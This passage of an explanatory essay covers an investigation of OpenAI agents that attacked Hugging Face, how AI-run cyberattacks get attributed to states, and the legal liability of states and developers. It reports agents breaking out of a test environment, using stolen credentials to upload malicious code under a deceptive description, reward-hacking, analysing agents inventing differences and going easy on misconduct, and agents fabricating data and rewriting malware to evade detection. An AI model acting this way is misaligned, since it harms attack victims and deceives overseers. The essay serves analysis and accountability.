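Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the three investigators could not have read them all. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR acknowledges that this analysis was unreliable. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

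The analysis also tended to be too lenient toward the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysing agent might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

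GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand, and they are probably right that they could not have done the work in six days without AI. Still, using a suspect model as the main analyst is a serious weakness. Repeating a sample of the analysis with an unrelated open-weight model would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have run that model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, without sending the transcripts outside the company.

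### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics objected that an inquiry is not independent when its subject chooses the dates, agrees the questions and can delete passages from the report. They also pointed out that the investigators had a reason to be gentle, because OpenAI could refuse to invite them back after another incident. Some thought the team was far too small, and that the law should require companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

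METR's investigators concede that their awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and say that OpenAI answered questions openly, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified. They also say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

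Both sides have a point, because the inquiry was much better at establishing what the agents did than what OpenAI did. The investigators tested their evidence about the agents, published its defects and reached some conclusions that differ from OpenAI's. They had little to say about OpenAI itself because the agreed terms excluded the most relevant questions, including how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The last question was pressing because, The Decoder reports, METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

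The main source for those questions is OpenAI's own report. Some of its admissions are damaging, and these are fairly credible because the company had no reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing systems outside its task. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any computer code, and any real examples of the agents' messages. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a firm hired by the suspect cannot replace an outside investigator.

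The Assad government gave the OPCW's investigators in Syria almost no access, but it couldn't delete anything from their reports. An inquiry needs both the access METR had and the OPCW's control over publication. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and security details, but someone outside the company should settle disputes over what to delete.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

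### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Investigators might still have identified OpenAI without its help. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, which could have demanded records from Modal and the storage company. OpenAI's server name would have been an obvious lead. Anyone could also examine the files that the agents had left in public repositories, and HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 of them.

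But an investigator who reached OpenAI this way would have had trouble telling whether it was the culprit or another victim. The intrusion had also passed through Modal's customer, whose only fault was running an insecure application. OpenAI's own agents had broken into its server, so the company could truthfully have said that someone had broken in.

Even if outsiders had established that the agents were OpenAI's, they would not have known that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, that hundreds of agents had coordinated it, or that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier, found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym and a similar test. Outsiders could perhaps have guessed from this that a test was involved, but they could not have confirmed the agents' motive without the transcripts.

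Most importantly, they could not have established that nobody ordered the attack. Hugging Face's logs showed a skilled intruder stealing credentials and spreading through its systems over a weekend, and a deliberate attack by criminals or a government looks the same. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If that company had refused to release its records, the American government would have had to decide how to respond without knowing whether the intrusion was deliberate or accidental.

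## How are AI-run attacks attributed to states now?

OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Governments accused of hacking rarely admit it, so someone else has to make the case against them. AI developers, security companies and governments all do this, using different evidence:

- AI developers have the accounts, prompts and outputs of the people who use their hosted models.
- Security companies see attacks on their customers' networks. They also search the internet for servers and files that attackers have left exposed.
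- Governments can add intercepted communications, informants and legal powers to demand records. Sometimes they act jointly, as when Britain, the EU and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022 for an attack that had disabled satellite modems across Europe.

Google develops the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

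A government that knows who attacked it still has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. The main account of that decision is *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2023), by Florian Egloff and Max Smeets. They argue that officials need to understand the operation and the attacker, as well as the diplomatic situation, the position of allies and the law. They also argue that more public attribution is not always better, because it carries risks that governments often understand poorly. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence of how much it knows.

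Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that existing scholarship on attribution assumes a human operator directs each action. That assumption can make an accusation misleading. If a state's AI agents chose a target nobody had given them, "your hackers attacked us" would be roughly true but would wrongly suggest that someone had intended the attack.

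### The usual clues

Investigators mostly rely on six kinds of clue.

| Clue | What it can suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers or accounts from an earlier attack point to the same group | Attackers rent, hijack and resell servers |
| Tools | Code that only one group is known to have points to that group | Other groups can steal or copy it |
| Targets | The choice of victims suggests who benefits | Several states, or criminals, may want the same data |
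| Working hours | The times of activity suggest a time zone | A time zone covers many countries |
| Language | Comments and notes suggest what the operators speak | Anyone can plant them |
| Intelligence sources | An intercept or informant may identify a unit or commander | Outsiders can rarely check them |

An attribution is much stronger when several independent clues agree. In 2018 the American security company FireEye linked a Russian state institute to Triton, malware that had attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. FireEye's clues included an internet address registered to the institute, Cyrillic file names and activity that matched Moscow working hours. The address was the most useful clue because it pointed to one organisation, whereas millions of people write in Cyrillic and work Moscow hours.

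### What "high confidence" means

Investigators often attach a confidence level to an attribution. US intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for judgements based on good information from several sources. "Moderate confidence" means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration, and "low confidence" means it is fragmentary or doubtful. The agencies warn that even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong.

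Companies use the same words but aren't bound by a common definition. The JIM at least published its evidence standards, so readers could look up what "sufficient" meant. Anthropic's announcement of its best-known case uses "high confidence" without defining it.

The label for the culprit matters as much as the confidence level. "State-sponsored" implies that a government directed or supported the attackers. "China-nexus" implies only some connection to China, and "Russian-speaking" does not imply any connection to a government. Lawfare reports that Bitdefender, a security company, has medium confidence that a group spying on governments in Central Asia is a "China-nexus actor". A headline calling the group "Chinese government hackers" would overstate both Bitdefender's confidence and the group's connection to the Chinese government.

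### Three cases compared

The published evidence varies widely across three cases from 2025 and 2026. In all three, investigators could describe the attacking system in detail. But Malik and colleagues' technical level also requires proof that a particular state controlled the system, and none of the published evidence establishes this.

| Case | Culprit named | Published grounds | What outsiders could check |
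|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | None that specifically point to China | Very little, except for victims with their own logs |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | No group; suspected Chinese hackers | Notes in Simplified Chinese and the choice of targets | The reasoning, and for Taiwan its own logs |
| Google, November 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers | Russian-language comments in the code | Whether such comments justify the label |

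### Anthropic's Chinese espionage case

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

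Anthropic's announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The full report, under the same title, states this as fact, with no confidence level and no reasons, so readers have to infer the grounds from its other details. The group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, but so are some criminal gangs. Its targets would interest a spy agency, though not only China's. It may have handed its access to other teams, which suggests a larger organisation but doesn't identify it. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools that anyone can download.

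Several analysts criticised the company for not releasing indicators of compromise, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. These are details such as server addresses and file hashes, which other security companies can look for in their own records. China routinely denies hacking other countries, but in this case its embassy in Washington declined to comment.

Anthropic may well have good evidence. It had the operators' accounts and prompts, and it shared intelligence with the authorities. It also had a reason to withhold some details, which could have helped other attackers avoid detection. But it could have said what kind of evidence pointed to China, such as payments, login addresses or a match with a known group, without revealing much.

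Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, also changes the company's wording, describing the same campaign as only "suspected state-sponsored". This may just be loose writing, but the company never published its reasons, so readers can't tell whether it has become less sure. Others have become more specific. Lawfare describes the campaign as an apparent experiment in supporting China's Ministry of State Security, which neither of Anthropic's 2025 documents names.

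There are doubts about what happened as well as who did it. Claude frequently overstated its findings during the attack and sometimes made up data, including passwords that didn't work, so a log in which it reports a theft doesn't prove that the theft happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions, but it also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence and describes no checks on that analysis. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its figure for the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

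The published evidence identifies the model and some accounts, but no person, unit or commander. The claim about China depends on trusting Anthropic.

### The attack on Taiwan

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, described an attack by AI agents on an Asia-Pacific government that it did not name. The Financial Times was the first to report details of the target, Taiwan, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The operators combined open-weight models with two freely available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that in about four days in early July, the system mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

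Dream found the attackers' workspace online, an archive of 1,395 files, so it did not need a provider's logs. From the files it learned in unusual detail how the attack worked, but little about who had ordered it.

The main clue to the attackers' origin is language. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* cites two facts as pointing to China: the operators communicated internally in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck objects that only the first fact concerns the attacker, because the second shows only that the victim was probably Taiwanese. He is right, and even the first fact is modest evidence,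 because Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese and a language model can write it for anyone.

Hogue-Spears still thinks the evidence supports a mainland Chinese-language operator, partly because the targets match what mainland China would want to collect. The targets included a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. That makes a mainland operator likely, but it could have been a state unit, a contractor, a patriotic volunteer or a thief hoping to sell the data.

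OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes another case from the same summer, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker known online as knaithe used Hermes with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to break into systems autonomously. Nothing links knaithe to the attack on Taiwan, but the case matters for attribution because an attack can evidently involve Chinese text and a Hermes agent without a government being behind it.

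Dream did not tie the attack to any group. TechRadar nevertheless opens its article by stating that China launched the attack, and reports only further down that Dream did not attribute it. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but did not publicly blame a state. Taiwan can compare the archive with its own logs, so it is better placed than anyone else to test Dream's account. The Chinese authorities did not respond to requests for comment.

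### Google's Russian-speaking hackers

Google's report on exploit_agent also began with an attacker's mistake. According to Le Fil IA's *Une IA capable de mener seule des cyberattaques frappe des sites français* (2026), Google's researchers found a malicious server that the operators had forgotten to protect or delete. The server held the hacking system and data from several victims.

The Russian note on where to enter access keys is better evidence than the other comments because it helps only someone who reads Russian. It could still be a false flag, so Google's label goes slightly beyond what the comments can prove. Le Fil IA is more careful and reports only that the attackers might be Russian speakers.

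The other evidence gives little reason to suspect a government. Otto reports that the victims appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education, which are not obvious targets for a spy agency. One script deleted backdoors that rival attackers had installed on hacked servers. Criminals competing for the same servers have a clear motive to do this, although spies might also want to keep other intruders out.

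Google does name states when it has more evidence. Google Cloud identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, as a user of PROMPTSTEAL, malware that uses a language model while it runs. Security companies have tracked APT28 for many years, so they can compare a new attack with its earlier ones, which they can't do for a newly discovered system on a forgotten server.

Google's attribution is the least ambitious of the three and the easiest to defend, because it makes no claim of state involvement at any level.

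### How AI weakens the old clues

Investigators used to treat skill as a sign of state involvement because only governments could afford large teams of experts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes exceptions. Operators who included undergraduates at a Chinese university used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. A lone activist used stolen access keys to attack European political parties. Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". If Anthropic relied partly on sophistication to attribute the 2025 campaign to China, this conclusion makes that part of its case look weaker.

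Shared tools also make attacks harder to attribute. PentAGI, a free program for running hacking agents, gives anyone who downloads it much of what the 2025 attackers had to build. Google has seen attackers use it and a similar framework, CAIRN, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Two attacks that use the same framework may have nothing else in common. The use of AI does not narrow the list of suspects either, because Google's researchers now assume that all attackers use it in some way, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

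Generated code also makes it harder to recognise an author. In one campaign that Anthropic disrupted, agents checked whether security products had detected the attackers' malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Investigators who compare samples from different attacks will find fewer matches, and published indicators of compromise will go out of date sooner.

Working hours are less useful for attribution when AI agents can run an attack around the clock. But the people directing them still sleep, so the times at which they approve the next stage may reveal more than thousands of automated requests. In the 2025 campaign, Claude would work for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person would then spend two to ten minutes reviewing the result. A provider can find those approvals in its logs, but a victim usually sees only the automated traffic.

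### More traces, but of what?

Automated attacks can also leave more evidence. Otto describes Google's attackers as giving up stealth for speed, and Lawfare calls the 2025 campaign noisy and error-prone. Agents also keep notes. Claude kept organised files on the services it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the progress of each intrusion, so that operators could resume the work or pass it on. A human hacker would be unlikely to keep such complete notes.

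A noisy attack can still go unnoticed. Hogue-Spears says that the Taiwan attack would have looked like an ordinary security scan in conventional logs. The sequence of actions across systems was the revealing part, such as an account suddenly visiting pages it had never used.

These traces also tend to show how an attack worked rather than who was behind it. Most clues to the attackers' identity in these cases came from human carelessness, such as a forgotten server or an exposed archive. Careful attackers will leave fewer such clues, and states have the resources to be careful. So AI probably makes it easier to reconstruct an attack but harder to connect it with a government.

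If so, intelligence sources will matter more, and those are the hardest for outsiders to check. Nayak and colleagues argue that an attribution standard should exclude claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. This would protect states from invented accusations but exclude much of the evidence that can identify a commander. They also mention sealed submissions, in which a court examines secret material privately. This protects sources but doesn't by itself let the accused state answer the evidence.

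### Can companies judge the misuse of their own models?

When a developer attributes an attack carried out with its model, it is also describing its own failure to prevent the attack. Blaming a powerful state makes that failure easier to excuse. A dramatic case can also advertise the product, and Anthropic argued in its 2025 announcement that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence.

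Anthropic also has a conflict of interest when it accuses competitors. In its September 2026 report, it accuses seven Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. Earlier that week, three American agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models in general. Their accusation supports Anthropic's broad claim, but not necessarily every detail about each competitor.

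Google had a similar conflict in May 2026, when it reported that hackers had used a language model to find a software flaw. It did not name the model and said only that it was most likely not Google's own Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Fortune, 2026). This may be correct, but it also directs suspicion away from Google's own product.

But some of the companies' disclosures are unflattering. Anthropic admitted that the 2025 attackers got past Claude's training partly by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. More importantly, nobody else had the same records. Each victim could see at most the attack on itself, while Anthropic could see that about 30 attacks belonged to one campaign and could warn the victims.

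A developer's evidence is too valuable to ignore, even though the developer has an interest in the case, but it deserves more trust on some questions than on others. The developer has direct records of the requests an account sent to the model. It usually has to infer which government the account's owner serves, much as any security company would. Independent reviewers should examine those inferences and would need confidential access to the account records to do so properly.

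Anthropic's 2026 report on a Russian espionage campaign shows that a company can publish much more without outside pressure. It gives several grounds for the attribution:

- One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".
- The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a focus on military drones.
- The methods were consistent with Russian state espionage.
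- Public reporting links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The report also names the malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts. They still need to guard against circular reporting, as the JIM did. If Anthropic relied on earlier public reports to identify the group, its finding is not fully independent confirmation of those reports.

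Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) calls this campaign "suspected Russia-linked", which fits the published evidence better than Anthropic's heading, "Russian espionage". Even here, Anthropic published an operator's online handle but no real name, military or intelligence unit, or commander.

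## When is a state or a developer legally responsible?

If investigators learned the real name of JackPoterz, the Russian-speaking operator in Anthropic's 2026 report, and found that this person lived in Moscow, that alone would not make Russia legally responsible. Ukraine would still need a rule of international law that treats the operator's acts as Russia's own. National law, mainly on negligence and defective products, would separately determine whether the model's developer owed the victims anything, and the answer would vary by country.

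### When an act counts as a state's own

A state is responsible for an act if the law treats the act as the state's own and the act breached one of the state's international obligations. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, point out that this rule also covers failures to act.

The rules on whose act it was come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept them as a statement of customary law, which binds all states. Three kinds of conduct matter most for AI-enabled attacks:

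- Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army or an intelligence service. Whatever an organ does in its official role is the state's act. Under Article 7, this is true even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders.
- Article 8 covers private people and groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that wasn't the state's at first but that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

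Article 4 applies well to AI. If a military cyber unit deploys an agent and the agent attacks a target that nobody gave it, the attack is still the state's act. Malik and colleagues rightly say that Article 8, which legal writers often use to ask whether the state controlled the system, is the wrong test here. Article 8 is about people outside the state, and a state that is responsible for soldiers who disobey orders should also be responsible for software that departs from its instructions. The state could still argue that an accidental attack breached no obligation, because some rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, arguably cover only deliberate conduct.

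The idea behind Article 11 comes partly from the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they stormed the building. But Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, which made it an act of the state. A government does not adopt an attack by patriotic hackers just by calling them heroes. It comes much closer if it takes over their stolen access and keeps using it.

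### The effective control test

Governments often work through contractors or criminals, and the legal dispute is then usually about what "control" means in Article 8. The ICJ set the test in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the ruling, financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning the whole operation were not enough to make a state responsible for the group's acts. Nicaragua had to show that the US had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law, and Nicaragua could not. The US still lost much of the case, because the court held that arming and funding the rebels was itself an unlawful intervention.

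The best-known criticism of the ICJ's Nicaragua test came from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its 1999 judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the tribunal argued that the test made it too easy for states to avoid responsibility by acting through proxies. It thought "overall control" of an organised armed group should be enough, meaning that the state supports the group and helps to plan its general activity. The ICJ rejected this standard in 2007 because it would make states responsible for conduct too far removed from their own decisions. Nayak and colleagues note that the International Law Commission's commentary also follows the Nicaragua test.

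Effective control is very hard to prove in hacking cases, as the critics say, and AI agents probably make it harder. A government can now pay a contractor for a result and leave the rest to the contractor's AI agents, so it may not exercise any day-to-day control. But the Tadić test would help less than it seems to, because the tribunal applied it only to organised groups and still required specific instructions for a private individual acting alone.

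Looking for instructions is usually more promising. Instructions, direction and control are alternatives under Article 8, so a state that told a contractor to attack a particular target is responsible even if it left the method to the contractor. One message naming the target could be more useful to investigators than years of payment records.

### When control cannot be proved

A state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. Lawyers call the care this requires "due diligence". The leading case concerns two British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing 44 sailors. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court also allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, since Britain could not investigate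 freely on Albanian territory.

This duty matters for AI-enabled attacks because the victim state can rely on what the state hosting the servers knew and what it did about the attack, without having to prove who ordered it. The victim can make sure the host government knows by sending it the server addresses and asking it to act. If the government ignores the request while the attack continues, the victim has a case that doesn't depend on intercepted messages or informants.

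The duty only requires a state to take the measures it reasonably can. The state doesn't have to succeed, and most lawyers think it need not monitor all the traffic on its networks. If it fails to take reasonable measures, it is responsible for that failure but not for the attack itself. An AI-run attack may also be over before a warning arrives. The attack on Taiwan, for example, lasted only about four days.

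Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that it does. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish a specific binding rule, and in 2015 a group of UN experts listed the duty as a voluntary norm. The British position is hard to justify because the rule in the Albanian case applied to a state's territory in general, so it should cover a rented server located there as well as a mine in the state's waters.

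### What makes a developer liable

A person who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them damage as a result. The damage must also be of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. A developer that had seen its model break into outside systems during testing would struggle to argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable.

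Legal responsibility is harder to establish when a malicious user causes the harm. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as an intervening act, which breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm. But they make an exception when the crime was the danger that the careless person should have guarded against. In 1970 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government could be liable to the owner of a yacht damaged by young offenders, who had escaped from custody on an island while their guards were in bed. The court reasoned that the damage was a very likely result of letting them escape.

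In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was in a similar position to the guards, because it was running dangerous agents in what it meant to be a closed environment. The developer of an open-weight model no longer has custody of the model after releasing it. A victim would have to argue that the release itself was careless, which is harder to prove because millions of people use the same model harmlessly.

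Some defendants have tried to blame the AI system itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts how Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Business groups worried that the bill would also stop companies from presenting evidence that a harm was unforeseeable or had another cause, but the final text explicitly allows such evidence. Victims must still prove the same things as before.

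### Software as a product

Product liability is easier for victims because they have to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, not that anyone was careless. Lawyers have long argued over whether software is a product. Florida is testing the question in court. Its June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes claims for both negligence and strict liability, which is liability without fault, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

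The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount.

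These rules would help many victims, but their scope is narrow:

- Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury and some damage to property and data. A company cannot claim for its own losses.
- The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.
- In most cases, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

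The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and because OpenAI had never put on the market the research model that carried out most of the attack.

### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" systems and describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable". California argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

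California is suing OpenAI under two state laws rather than for ordinary negligence. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The other law, on public nuisance, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

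The deception claim looks stronger. California can compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records, and it doesn't have to show what the attack cost anyone. The nuisance claim is harder to make. The known damage fell on a few organisations, so the state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public generally. American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. A California appeal court largely upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, partly because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a similar judgment against an opioid maker in 2021.

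California wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only about $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

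In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. The first argument may backfire in court, because if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could foresee it. The second argument is better because OpenAI's openness after the attack, though it doesn't excuse any earlier carelessness, could persuade a judge that the company needs less supervision.

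OpenAI's formal defence to the state's suit is not due until mid-December at the earliest, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the court papers. OpenAI also faces other suits. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes a September suit by a public interest law group, which argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving more than one company's models, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

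### An invented case: the disabled hospital

In a hypothetical case, state A pays a contractor to carry out a cyberattack. The contractor adapts an open-weight model made by company B, runs it on computers rented in state C, and disables a hospital in state D. Some patients die. The table shows what D or the victims would have to prove against each party.

| Party | What someone would have to prove | Hardest part |
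|---|---|---|
| State A | An official told the contractor to carry out the attack, or A directed or effectively controlled it | Finding the instruction |
| State C | C knew that someone was using computers on its territory for the attack, could have acted, and did not | Showing that C knew in time |
| Company B | B was careless in releasing the model, or the model was defective, and this caused the harm | The contractor's own crime, and the availability of other models |
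| The contractor | The contractor intended to break into computers without permission | Identifying and arresting the contractor |

Proof that A paid the contractor would not be enough to attribute the attack to A. Under the Nicaragua ruling, though, D could argue that the funding was itself an unlawful intervention. That would be a less serious violation than the attack, but D could prove it with bank records.

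The case against A is harder to make if the AI system chose the hospital. Suppose A ordered the contractor only to steal files from D's health ministry, and the agents shut down the hospital while looking for passwords. Nayak and colleagues argue that autonomy makes no difference to either Article 4 or Article 8. That is right for state organs but seems hasty for contractors, because Article 7 doesn't cover private people. The test in the International Law Commission's commentary is whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. D could reasonably argue that damage to connected systems is incidental to any break-in by autonomous agents. A would reply that it had asked only for files. A couldn't make that reply if it had used a military unit instead of a contractor.

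C is not legally responsible merely because a company on its territory rented out computers. If D sent C the server addresses on the first day and C's police did nothing for a week, D would have a good case against C. D would have no case if C shut the servers down within hours, even if patients had already died.

B's best defence to a negligence claim would be that the contractor could have used another developer's model and done the same damage. That would be persuasive if several open-weight models were equally capable, but much less so if B's was clearly the best at hacking. The victims would also want B's test results, because if B had found that a little extra training removed the model's safeguards, it would struggle to argue that the contractor's adaptation was unforeseeable.

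If D were an EU member and B had released the model after 9 December 2026, the families of the dead patients could seek compensation under the new directive, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses under it. B would probably argue that the directive does not cover a free model. The families could answer that B gave the model away to attract customers to its paid services, which is a commercial activity. They would also have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model is defective because it follows a criminal's instructions, and that the defect existed before the contractor altered the model. No court has yet decided these points.

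The contractor's guilt is the simplest legal question in the case, because deliberately breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in most countries. The agents' choice of target wouldn't excuse the break-in, though it might make it harder to convict the contractor for the deaths. But the contractor may live in A, which has an obvious reason not to hand them over.

None of these findings excludes the others. A could be responsible for ordering the attack, C for ignoring it and B for a careless release, and the contractor could also go to prison.

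### Does autonomy leave a gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can be responsible only for what they can control or at least foresee. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't always predict or control what it does, and the machine itself can't be responsible. He concluded that nobody is responsible when such a machine does harm that nobody could foresee.

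The usual argument is that whoever decided to deploy an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes, even if no one intended that particular harm, just as someone who releases a dangerous animal in a city is responsible without knowing whom it will bite. This principle already applies to states under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which doesn't require anyone to have intended the particular act.

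Nayak and colleagues want to write the principle into a treaty. Under their draft, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for harm the weapon does within the limits of the authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system scored well on a scale of human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception is a mistake because it would give states a defence they don't have now. A state is already responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority.

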